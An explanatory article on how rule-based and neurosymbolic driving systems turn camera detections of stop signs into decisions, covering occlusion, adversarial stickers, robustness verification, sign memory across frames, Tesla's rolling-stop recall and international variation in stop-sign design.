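# Rule-based driving decisions when traffic signs are hidden, unusual or overridden

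## From a camera image to a decision to stop

A stop sign requires the drivers who face it to halt before they enter a junction. For engineers who build automated driving systems, finding a red octagon in a camera image and working out what the car should do about it are separate computing problems. Many research prototypes use a neural network, a program tuned on large numbers of labelled examples, to interpret the image. They then use explicit rules that a person can read to decide what the car should do. Researchers call this combination a neurosymbolic system.

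Gilpin and Ilievski, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, give the usual case for combining neural perception with symbolic reasoning. Driving requires both low-level perception and reasoning about regulations and other people's intentions, and sensor data alone do not contain the regulations. Context also changes which rule a driver should use. In their example, a neighbouring car flashes its high beams, and the right response may be to switch on one's own headlights or to watch for a hazard further on, depending on where and how the other driver flashes them.

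### An ordinary sign, step by step

A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h on a clear day, with an ordinary red octagonal STOP sign 40 metres ahead. The scores in this example are invented, but real systems follow the same steps.

A detector searches the camera image for regions that probably contain a sign and draws a box around each. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the chip maker Qualcomm and note that a sign 200 metres away may fill as little as 10 by 10 pixels. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the same sign is about 50 pixels wide at 40 metres. Suppose the detector outputs one box, which the software names sign1, with a confidence of 0.96.

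A second network then scores what is inside the box, and designers can have it score either classes or attributes. Class scores are split among the possible signs and add up to one, for example 0.97 for a stop sign, 0.02 for a yield sign and 0.01 for a speed limit. Attributes are visible properties of a sign, such as its shape, colour and wording. Each is scored separately, so several scores can be high at once, for example 0.98 for octagon, 0.96 for red and 0.93 for the word STOP. Researchers often train and test the class version on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which *Smaller is Better* (2025) describes as more than 50,000 images of 43 sign classes, with real-world variation in lighting, occlusion, viewing angle and motion blur.

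In ordinary logic, a statement either holds or does not, so rules cannot use a score of 0.93 directly. A threshold converts scores into facts, which are symbolic statements about the scene. With a threshold of 0.80, all three attributes pass, and the software records `octagon(sign1)`, `red(sign1)` and `wording(sign1, stop)`. This step discards how far each score is from the threshold, so a wording score of 0.81 yields the same fact as a score of 0.99, while a score of 0.79 yields no fact. Raising the threshold removes phantom signs but also loses some real ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

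Two rules finish the job:

`stop_sign(S) ← octagon(S), red(S), wording(S, stop)`

`must_stop ← stop_sign(S), ahead(S)`

The arrow means "if", and the commas mean "and". A separate component supplies `ahead(sign1)` from the position of the box. The rules then derive `must_stop`, and the planner responds by braking. Stopping from 50 km/h with gentle braking of 2.5 metres per second squared takes about 39 metres, so if the stop line is beside the sign, the car has roughly one metre to spare.

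The software repeats these steps many times a second because single images are unreliable. A tracker links the boxes that mark the same sign in successive images. Lazar and colleagues tested trackers on a part of the Qualcomm data chosen for its frequent occlusions and rapid changes of viewpoint. The detector alone found 73 percent of the labelled signs, and 66 percent of its detections were correct. With the best tracker, these figures rose to 74 and 71 percent. The tracker mostly reduced false detections, which a rule would otherwise have treated as real signs.

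*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that covers every step from camera image to driving decision. The paper proposes labelling each image with facts, such as `traffic_signs(stop, 1)` for a stop sign at time step 1, and feeding them to a catalogue of 35 driving rules. The rules also take an intent from the navigation system, such as "continue in lane" or "turn left", and output an action such as brake, cruise or change lane. Default rules propose each action, and exceptions filter it out when it would be unsafe. The paper claims that decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct, but most of the difficulties in this subject come from incorrect rules or inputs.

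The paper's sample scene lists a stop sign and a green traffic light at the same moment. The stop-sign fact has fields for the type of sign and the time, but none for the lane or approach that the sign governs, so a rule can't use that fact to determine whether the sign or the light controls this car.

Conflicting evidence in an image can leave a rule-based system without a decision. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), which concerns deliberate tampering with neurosymbolic systems, gives a short set of driving rules. They derive "stop" when an image contains evidence for stopping and none for going, and "move forward" in the opposite case. If both kinds of evidence are present, another rule marks the combination as invalid, and the rules derive neither action. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since it makes "forward and stop" an impossible label, but a moving car needs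 a further instruction for that case.

The rule can be a written sentence instead of a formula. In the field experiment of *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that matches pictures with text assigned categories to 34 signs along a route, and the system then generated a traffic rule for each. The rule for a parking sign permitted parking only in the designated area and without obstructing traffic. Written rules are easier for people to check, but a planner still has to convert the sentence into a manoeuvre.

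### Learned driving, and what companies disclose

An end-to-end driving network has no layer of facts between the camera image and the driving decision. Kothawade and colleagues contrast their approach with NVIDIA's PilotNet project, in which engineers trained a deep network on recorded driving to choose a trajectory and how much to brake and accelerate. The network picks the trajectory from a short list that includes staying in lane, changing to the left lane and taking an exit ramp. A network like this may well halt at stop signs, since the drivers in its training data did. But it need not contain a statement such as "stop sign ahead" that an engineer could inspect or a rule could use.

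The pipeline's main advantage is that engineers can trace its errors. The logic engine in AUTO-DISCERN attaches a proof to each action, so a developer can see whether the camera missed the sign or the rule mishandled it. The drawback is that the pipeline discards everything in the image that nobody defined as a fact. An end-to-end network can use undefined cues, such as a road worker's posture, but its failures are harder to locate. Kothawade and colleagues object that learned systems do not cover situations absent from their training data. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own design, because trained networks supply the facts.

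Some systems combine the two approaches. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) observe in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that rule-based planners fell out of favour because they were rigid but remain relevant because people can interpret them. One system in the survey looks up the traffic regulations that apply to the scene and removes forbidden manoeuvres from the planner's options, such as lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone.

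Outsiders mostly don't know which arrangement a given commercial car uses at a stop sign. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). An explicit rule, a learned network or some mixture could produce that behaviour. In a statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*, Waymo says it uses machine-learning models to detect and respond to an officer's hand signals or a construction worker holding a stop sign, but it gives no rules.

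The most detailed disclosure came through a recall. In January 2022 Tesla notified the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about a "rolling stop" feature in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which 53,822 cars potentially carried. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without halting first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of them necessary:

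- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- its speed was below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility on the approach was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* lists the same conditions for owners, and the company disabled the feature with a software update.

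This is a general duty with an exception, so it has the form of a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion follows unless contrary information blocks it. The traffic law contained no such exception, so the software could execute the rule perfectly and still break the law. Several of the conditions also depend on judgements that the list does not define. "Relevant" and "sufficient" stand for the output of other components, and the recall report gives no thresholds for either, so an outsider who has read the rule still could not predict what the car would do at a particular junction.

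### Four departures from the ordinary case

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave an early public account of the many unusual forms stop signs take. He lists the talk on his website as "AI for Full Self-Driving", given at the ScaledML conference in 2020, and he gave a version later that year at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Roboflow (2020), a vendor of computer-vision tools, sorted the examples in the CVPR version into four groups: signs that were partly hidden, signs that were not on posts, signs that did not require a stop, and signs that are active only part of the time, such as those on a school bus, a swinging gate or a road worker's pole. Karpathy argued that Tesla could not settle for 95 percent of cases because customers already had the product.

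Tesla addressed hidden stop signs by collecting more data. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a newsletter report on the ScaledML talk, engineers noticed the problem partly because the boxes around foliage-covered signs flickered on and off. They trained a model to find such signs and sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The team then used the tens of thousands of new examples to improve the model. This method helps with signs the network fails to detect, but it helps less when the network clearly detects a sign that doesn't require a stop, because the car must still work out what the sign means for it.

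That difference suggests sorting the departures by where the error enters. Four terms cover most of the ground.

A perturbation is a change to the image or to the sign's surface that leaves the meaning unchanged for a human. Stickers, graffiti and strips of tape are typical. Kothawade and colleagues illustrate how a network can misread such signs with a stop sign classified as a speed limit, and a limit of 35 read as 85 because of a small piece of tape. The system then applies its driving rule correctly to incorrect information.

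Occlusion occurs when something such as leaves, snow or a truck hides part or all of a sign. If leaves cover the lettering, the system still has `octagon(sign1)` and `red(sign1)` but loses the wording. The rule above requires all three facts, so it no longer fires, even if the remaining two are true.

An atypical sign differs from the standard form used where the system was trained. It may be home-made, out of date or standard in another country. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021) reports that US states follow the federal standards to varying degrees and that many signs on the road match no known standard. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), which uses images from around the world, puts the possible number of sign designs in the thousands and groups a selection of them into 313 classes.

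Applicability is whether a correctly read sign binds this vehicle at this place and time. When applicability changes, the car should not stop, or should stop for a different length of time, even if every attribute of the sign is standard and every score is high.

| Departure | Is the fact right? | Is the conclusion right? |
|---|---|---|
| None: ordinary sign | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbation | Often not: missing, or replaced by another | Wrong if the false fact reaches the rule |
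| Occlusion | True as far as it goes, but incomplete | Wrong if the rule needs what is hidden |
| Atypical form | Attributes can be right while the class is wrong | Wrong if the rule's definition excludes the form |
| Changed applicability | Yes | No |

Where the error occurs with an atypical sign depends on whether the designer chose attributes or classes as the facts the rules use. If someone repaints a stop sign green, a system that works with attributes can correctly record the color, the octagonal shape and the word STOP, but still fail because its rule requires red. A system that works with classes may fail to classify the object as a stop sign, so the fact itself is false. Both systems miss the stop, but the first needs an edited rule and the second a retrained network.

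Two cautions apply to the table. One sign can be unusual in several ways at once, so *CueCAn* (2023), a study of missing signs, annotates about 10,000 signs for occlusion, tilt and damage, and has further labels for non-standard colours and shapes. A correct action is also weak evidence that the car's information was correct. A car that misses a hidden stop sign may still stop because a pedestrian steps out, and a test that records only where the car stopped would count that as a success.

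### Cases that strain the division

In 2024 an Arizona content creator, Jason Carr, stood in view of Waymo's cars wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, and they stopped, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Carscoops, a car news site, adds that a car stopped even when he stood on the sidewalk, and that the results were less consistent at night, possibly because cloth reflects less light than a road sign. The fact "a red octagon with the word STOP is visible" was true, but the fact "there is a stop sign" was false. The shirt doesn't quite fit any of the four departures, which all start from a real sign. A rule writer therefore needs a prior condition, missing from the two rules above, that the object is a traffic sign.

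Billboards raise the same problem, and some show video. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes experiments in which researchers at Ben Gurion University triggered a driver-assistance system by inserting a few frames of a stop sign into a digital billboard's video. Requiring a sign to persist for about a second would filter out such a flash, but not a sign printed on a poster. Kothawade and colleagues suggest that a system should reason about several "worlds", so that a car on a billboard belongs to the advertisement and the car ahead belongs to the street. This helps only if the system can first tell from the image which world an object belongs to.

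A stop sign lying face-out on the back of a truck is a real sign, made to the standard and perhaps fully legible. A car that stops for it has correctly identified a stop sign but wrongly concluded that it must obey it, so the error is one of applicability. A rule to ignore any moving stop sign would also make the car ignore those carried by school buses and road workers, which drivers must obey. Carr suspected that Waymo's software had mistaken him for a construction worker with a sign. If so, the car's mistake was a side effect of caution around real road workers, where an error matters more.

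The worker's sign is mounted unusually but is still binding, so both the fact and the conclusion "must stop" are correct. The conclusion is too coarse, though, because it leaves out when the driver may proceed. At a fixed sign the driver stops, checks and proceeds when the way is clear, but at a worker's sign the driver must wait until the worker turns it round or waves traffic on. A single `stop` action would start the manoeuvre correctly but might end it too early.

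Suppose next that a road crew has tied a bag over a stop sign because new traffic lights now control the junction. In the camera image, the sign is simply occluded. The bag differs legally from snow, however, because the crew put it there to take the sign out of force. A system that became very good at recognising hidden octagons from their outline would correctly detect the stop sign and then stop where it should not. Improving one row of the table can thus make another row worse, unless the system also checks what the cover is and who put it there.

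Last, a small plate below the stop sign may read "except right turn". If the software reads only the octagon, its facts are true but incomplete, much as with occlusion. Even when it also reads the plate and has all the facts, whether the sign requires the car to stop still depends on whether the car is turning right.

### The same picture with two duties

That last case proves that better recognition of the sign cannot determine whether it applies. Suppose a car is 40 metres before a junction with a stop sign and an "except right turn" plate, and its camera takes one picture. The planned route goes straight on in scene A and turns right in scene B, but the car's position, the light and every pixel are identical.

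In scene A the car must stop. In scene B it need not come to a full stop, although it must still give way to anyone crossing. The scenes differ in the car's route, which the picture does not show. Any procedure whose only input is the picture must therefore return the same answer for both, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Even a flawless reading of the octagon and plate would not help, because they are the same in both scenes.

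The proof does not show that rules are better than learning, because an end-to-end network that receives the route as a second input can also treat the scenes differently, just as AUTO-DISCERN can through its intent. Some questions about whether a sign applies can also be answered from the camera image alone. A stop sign that faces a side road may look identical to one that faces the car's own road when the image is cropped to the sign's bounding box, but the full image usually shows the lanes and kerbs that distinguish them.

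Some datasets have long recorded information about whether a sign or light applies to the vehicle. According to *Smaller is Better*, the LISA dataset of 7,855 annotated US signs records whether each sign is on a side road. For traffic lights, *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) uses a label called salience, equivalent to what an earlier dataset called relevance. A light is salient if it carries information for the vehicle's planned route, so the same photograph of a junction can need different labels depending on where the car is going. *SignEye* (2024) criticized earlier work on signs for not connecting them to the vehicle's position, and proposed identifying the car's lane and road first, then matching signs to them.

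The Qualcomm system attempts this at a larger scale, as a separate step after detection. It discards signs that are outside the drivable area, more than 100 metres away, or facing away from the car. For the rest, a dedicated classifier predicts whether the content applies to the car's current trajectory, and the planner receives only the signs that pass. Lazar and colleagues report that the pipeline misses 0.49 percent of signs across 221,068 test sequences. That figure counts only signs the system failed to detect, so it would not change if the system detected a stop sign but assigned it to the wrong lane.

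## Perturbed and partly hidden signs

Stickers, branches and heavy rain all interfere with the facts that perception passes to the rules. How much interference a system can tolerate depends on the kind. The most exact definition of tolerance covers only the simplest kind, a small change to pixel values.

### Robustness as a pair of bounds

Take an image x and a system that gives a probability p to some answer y, such as "the car must stop". Choose a small number ε (epsilon) and consider every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x. Among these images there is a lowest and a highest probability that the whole system can give to y:

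`lowest = min p(y | x′)` and `highest = max p(y | x′)`, over all x′ with `‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε`

The double bars stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. Suppose the system acts on y whenever the probability of y is above 0.5. If the lowest probability is 0.6, no change within the limit can alter the decision. The system is then robust at x for that ε, although its original answer may still be wrong. The bounds give a stronger result than testing because they cover all images altered within the limit, while testers can try only some of them.

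*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds for networks and rules together. The systems it verifies skip the threshold step and pass the probability of each fact to the rules. In its driving example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. The first estimates whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and the second chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to take exactly one of the two actions.

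The outputs satisfy these rules if the car brakes, or if it accelerates with no red light and no car in front. That gives a formula:

`p(rules hold) = p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front))`

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the result is 0.724. For larger sets of rules, software can produce the formula automatically, which is called knowledge compilation. The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the researchers attach it to the networks like a few extra layers and run existing verification software on the combined system.

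The software then calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. In an invented example, changes of up to ε could move braking anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, the red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and the car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. Using the least favourable end of every range gives a lower bound of 0.606, and using the most favourable ends gives an upper bound of 0.86. The true value cannot fall outside these bounds, but they are wider than necessary. The lower bound combines braking at 0.6 with accelerating at 0.2, which cannot happen because the two always add up to one. Accounting for this narrows the range to between 0.612 and 0.83.

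An exact calculation avoids the slack but may have to try every combination of range ends, which means more than a billion combinations for 30 uncertain facts. Manginas and colleagues compared the shortcut with exact calculation through the rules on a task in which a network reads handwritten digits and rules add them up. At an ε of 0.001, both methods certified 90.60 percent of two-digit sums as robust. For five digits, the shortcut certified 76.67 percent and the exact calculation 78.31 percent. At an ε of 0.01, the exact calculation did not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours.

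The driving test used dashcam frames that satisfied the two rules. The object network was right 97.2 percent of the time on test images, and the action network 96.3 percent. Verification took about a tenth of a second per image.

| Largest change to any pixel value (ε) | Test images certified as robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

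If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that step, far too small for anyone to notice, and the method could not certify any image against it. Some of those images may still be robust, because the method's bounds are loose and it can fail to certify a robust image. According to the paper, networks trained with verification in mind should do considerably better.

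The certificate is also limited because the formula measures only whether the two networks' outputs agree with the rules, not whether they match what is on the street. If a perturbation made both networks miss a red light, the first would report no light, the second would accelerate, and the formula would still return a value close to one.

### Why leaves and snow do not fit

A leaf changes a few pixels by a large amount. To include a dark leaf on a white letter, ε would have to be around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the definition would then allow every other pixel to change by 0.8 too. The set of allowed images would contain almost any other road sign, so no useful system could be robust over all of it.

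An alternative that fits leaves better is to limit how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes. On a sign 50 pixels wide, leaves covering a fifth of the box change about 500 of its 2,500 pixels. But 500 freely chosen pixels are also enough to repaint the lettering, so the set of allowed images still includes signs with a different meaning. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, note that formal verification mostly handles such pixel limits and that proving robustness even to a simple rotation is hard. They warn that a proof about pixels can create a false sense of security about other kinds of change.

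A thin layer of snow can completely hide the number on a speed-limit sign, leaving only a red rim around a white disc. The limit could then be 30 or 50. Robustness in the sense above would require the system to keep its original answer, but a sensible system should become less certain.

Missing context is a stranger case because the correct decision can change while the image stays the same. The two scenes with the "except right turn" plate are identical pixel for pixel, so a system that uses only the picture makes the same decision in both. It is therefore perfectly robust across the two scenes, even though its decision is wrong in one of them.

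### Tests with stickers, weather and obstructions

Proofs cover little of what happens to signs, so most of the evidence comes from tests. The best-known early example is RP2, a method for designing stickers that Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated on physical stop signs in 2018. The stickers left the sign legible to people, but object detectors failed to find it. Wang, Xie and colleagues later reproduced the attack against a detector whose workings the attacker knew (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). The attack hid the sign in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10 percent of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Other researchers later used RP2 images to test rules about a sign's attributes.

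Berghoff and colleagues examined a wider range of changes, most of them accidental. They trained two networks on the German GTSRB images, which classified 99.0 and 97.4 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For each kind of change, they searched for a version that produced a wrong label and counted an image as robust only if the search failed. Both networks scored at least 93.9 percent for robustness to random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness or hue. When every pixel could change slightly and independently, about half the images stayed robust for the less accurate network and virtually none for the more accurate one. They describe robustness to a single sticker of varying size and position as "very low indeed".

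Shifting and rescaling a sign together did more harm than the two changes' separate effects added up. Shifting left 94.7 percent of images robust and rescaling left 93.0 percent, so at least 87.7 percent passed both tests. Only 85.5 percent were robust to the combination, which means some images withstood each change alone but failed when the two were combined. The researchers expected carmakers' networks, which are trained far more extensively, to score higher.

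The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats work on rain, fog, blur and occlusion as a main direction of current research on signs. Video has proved much harder than photographs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) took three systems that had done well on photographs from night drives in India and ran them on the source videos. A standard detection score fell by 20 to 30 points for all three, and the leader's fell from 94.46 to 65.73. The photograph collection had left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, which a moving car has to deal with.

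Their own system correctly labelled 75 percent of sign appearances in dense city traffic, 69 percent in rain and 62 percent on unlit rural roads. It correctly labelled 37 percent on a route with unfamiliar signs, some of them known types in non-standard forms and others absent from the training data. Most of the accuracy lost in the dark came from signs the system missed, while most of the loss with unfamiliar signs came from signs it found but named wrongly, often with high confidence.

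Detecting a sign too late can be as bad as missing it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road, so the researchers required five detectors to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before that point, which they did with a clear view. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in good weather, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and did not pass 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres of the sign. By the paper's formula, braking alone takes about 12.4 metres from this speed, which leaves the car roughly a metre, or less than a tenth of a second, to react.

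Rain at night made detection unstable in the same scene. Average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would have added the stop sign to its facts, removed it and added it again while the car covered about four metres.

In another run the weather was clear, but the researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. Confidence dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, and the five detectors largely agreed on the low figure. Engineers sometimes use disagreement between models to flag difficult scenes, but here it would have given little warning.

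These cases were selected from about 2,000 simulated scenarios, and the detectors performed well in many of those scenarios. The detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, so the distances are weak evidence about any particular car. However, the method of judging a detection by the distance left to stop applies to other detectors too.

Newer models that can describe an image in words may explain a sign fluently but wrongly. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, covered parts of 30 British signs and asked systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain them. One automated judge scored each answer for quality out of ten, and a stricter one decided whether it meant the same as a reference text. With the whole sign visible, the strict judge rejected 21.7 percent of the answers that had scored above seven. With 30 percent or less visible, it rejected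 between 54 and 63 percent of such answers. Both judges were language models and the researchers wrote the reference texts, so the rise in rejections is more informative than the absolute rates.

The position of the cover also mattered. Answers worsened more gradually when a block covered the sign from the bottom up than when it was placed at random, because the top often held the distinguishing text or symbol. The percentage of the sign that is hidden is therefore a poor measure of whether a rule that needs particular facts can still be applied. Foliage over the lower third of a stop sign may leave the word readable, while a narrow strip across the middle hides it.

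The main evidence that bad weather need not matter much comes from the Qualcomm system, which combines cameras with laser ranging. Lazar and colleagues report that it missed 0.52 percent of signs in clear weather, 0.34 percent in moderate rain and 0.27 percent in heavy snow. They found a similar pattern in cities and attributed it to lower speed, because a slower car collects more images of each sign and its tracker has more chances to recover from a brief obstruction. Lower speed may also explain the result in snow. However, the categories describe the weather during the drive, so we cannot tell from them how often the system read a sign that had snow on it. Clear-weather sequences also dominate the data.

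### Four commercial cars

Most sticker research has used detectors that anyone can download. Wang and colleagues tested the stickers on commercially sold cars and presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. By agreement with the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were five functions to test.

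The researchers tried three published attacks, including RP2, against each function, and prepared each attack on two public detectors. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. A car drove towards the sign at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have, so the tests did not measure braking.

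Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign in all three runs, and both worked against stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both types. The success rate was 33.3 percent for the six combinations aimed at that function and 6.67 percent overall. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on detectors other than the one used to design them. Their figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, at 18.9 percent, and succeeded in one combination, while the attack with the highest, at 89.8 percent, never succeeded.

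The researchers ran each combination only three times. A sticker that worked 60 percent of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6 percent of cases, so one combination with no successes is weak evidence, but 28 such combinations make the low overall success rate fairly secure for these conditions. The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because that share includes all sales by the five candidate brands, and the researchers tested only four of those brands, with one model from each.

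### Remembering a sign until the car has passed it

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remembered signs by place. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary tracking software typically forgets an object within three seconds. The researchers named the behaviour spatial memorization, and it amounts to a pair of rules about persistence, in which T is a moment in time:

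`in_force(S, T) ← detected(S, T)`

`in_force(S, T+1) ← in_force(S, T), not passed(S, T+1)`

The first rule stores the sign in memory, and the second keeps it there until the car has passed the sign's position. The second rule doesn't require the camera to see the sign, so the car still remembers it if a truck pulls in front of it. The cars stored speed limit signs in the same way but displayed the new limit only after passing the sign, where the limit begins.

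Such a memory makes a real sign harder to hide. Suppose the car has ten separate moments at which it could detect the sign, and a sticker has a 0.9 chance of hiding it at each. Assume also that the moments are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the others. To keep the sign out of memory, the sticker must succeed all ten times:

`0.9^10 ≈ 0.35`

A sticker that works on 90 percent of images therefore hides the sign from the car on only 35 percent of approaches. The memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If a poster or reflection has a 0.1 chance of passing for a stop sign at each moment, one success is enough to put it in memory:

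`1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65`

An error that affects one image in ten thus produces a remembered stop sign on 65 percent of approaches.

This calculation assumes that errors at different moments are independent, but successive images share the same light, sticker and camera, so a detector that fails at one moment will probably fail at the next. If the detector failed either at all ten moments or at none, the hiding rate would stay at 90 percent and the false-sign rate at 10 percent. Real approaches probably fall between this case and full independence.

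Wang and colleagues use a version in which the chances vary with distance. They divide the approach into n bands and measure the hiding rate f in each. The number of moments depends on the length of the approach d, the car's speed v and the time t that the car needs to memorize a sign:

`hiding rate for the whole approach = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d / nvt)`

RP2 averaged 56.8 percent over six distance bands, but it was much weaker in the nearest bands than in the farthest. The formula gives about 15 percent over 30 metres at 30 mph, with one second to memorize. The paper's average over several speeds and shorter memorization times is 6.6 percent.

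The formula also implies that, if memory protects the car, the rooftop test conditions favoured the manufacturers, because a car at 5 mph has six times as long to detect a sign as one at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the attacks so rarely worked, but their results make that less clear. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed twice had it. Two stop-sign functions are too few to refute the explanation, but other differences between the cars, such as their detection networks, must also have mattered.

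### When the remembered reading is wrong

The second persistence rule preserves false detections as well as correct ones. If one image out of hundreds yields a false `detected(sign1)`, the stop sign remains in force until the car passes the spot, even if no later image shows a sign.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether a later reading of a sign replaces the stored one, which matters when a reading is wrong. If it does not, the car keeps its first reading, made from farthest away, when the sign looks smallest. If it does, a mistake just before the sign can overwrite several correct readings. The driver would then see the wrong speed limit, and with a stop sign the display might alternate between two signs.

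Mishra and colleagues tested a more careful rule, which keeps the last five readings of each sign and locks a label once at least three of them agree with enough confidence. A locked label changes only if three of the five readings support another label with clearly higher confidence. With this rule, the system gave the correct label 75.33 percent of the time in city traffic. When the system instead locked on the first confident reading, labels seldom changed, but many were wrong from the start. That version was correct 62.64 percent of the time, compared with 64.75 percent for a version with no memory.

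The benefit depends on the rest of the system. When the researchers added their tracking, locking and filtering to a competing recogniser, its accuracy fell from 72.90 to 66.98 percent. The escape condition also works only if there is an alternative label. It can change a misread 80 to a 30, but it cannot help when no sign is detected. What a system may conclude from a missing detection is a separate problem.

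Voting keeps out false signs, but it also keeps out real signs that the camera rarely detects. With the same ten independent moments as before, suppose a sign enters memory only if it appears in at least three of five consecutive readings. A false sign with a 0.1 chance of appearing at each moment now enters memory on at most 5 percent of approaches, down from 65 percent. A real stop sign behind branches, which the camera also detects one time in ten, is just as unlikely to enter memory. The sticker that hid a sign on 35 percent of approaches would now hide it on at least 95 percent.

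*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) gives a small-scale example of this trade. Its speed-limit reader for roadworks compares two or three consecutive images before accepting a sign. In about 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs, it made one false detection and never misread a number, but it found only 54 percent of the signs, with most of the trouble in night rain and heavy fog. Speed-limit signs often repeat along a road, and the reader caught at least one in nine of ten clips. Stop signs usually are not repeated, so a system that misses one cannot rely on detecting the next.

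Even a correct reading can go out of date before the car passes the sign. Suppose a road worker holds up a STOP sign and then turns it round to show SLOW. Under the two rules above, the car could never proceed, because the stop stays in force until the car has passed the worker, which the stop itself forbids. A persistence rule for portable signs therefore needs a second condition for ending a sign's effect, such as a confident reading of the other face.

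## Defining a stop sign by shape, colour and wording

The stop-sign rule described earlier requires an octagon, the colour red and the word STOP. Drivers must also stop at many signs that lack one or two of these features, and a few signs with all three do not require a stop at their location.

### Necessary, sufficient and typical attributes

An attribute is necessary if every stop sign has it, so its absence rules out a stop sign. It is sufficient if only stop signs have it, so its presence shows that the sign is a stop sign. It is typical if most stop signs have it and most other signs lack it, so its presence is good evidence but not proof.

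Under the rule for the ordinary junction, each attribute is necessary, because no other rule can derive `stop_sign`, and the three together are sufficient. Both assumptions are about the signs themselves, so an attribute can be missing from the facts when something hides it, even if every stop sign has it.

### Signs that break the definition

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), or Vienna Convention, which has 75 parties. Its text, as published in Estonia's official gazette, Riigi Teataja, allows two kinds of stop sign. One is a red octagon with the word "stop" in white. The other is a white or yellow circle with a red border, containing a small give-way triangle with the word above it in black or dark blue. On both signs, the word may be in English or the country's own language.

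Each country tells the UN which form it has chosen. The UN record lists 42 countries with the octagon and five with the circle: Bahrain, Cuba, Pakistan, San Marino and Senegal. These are formal choices, some decades old, so they do not prove which signs are on the roads today. Japan is not a party, and its stop sign is a solid red triangle that points down.

Stop signs also vary in colour. AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign* mentions blue and green ones on private property in Hawaii. A wiki is much weaker evidence than a treaty, but one blue stop sign is enough to show that a rule requiring red can fail.

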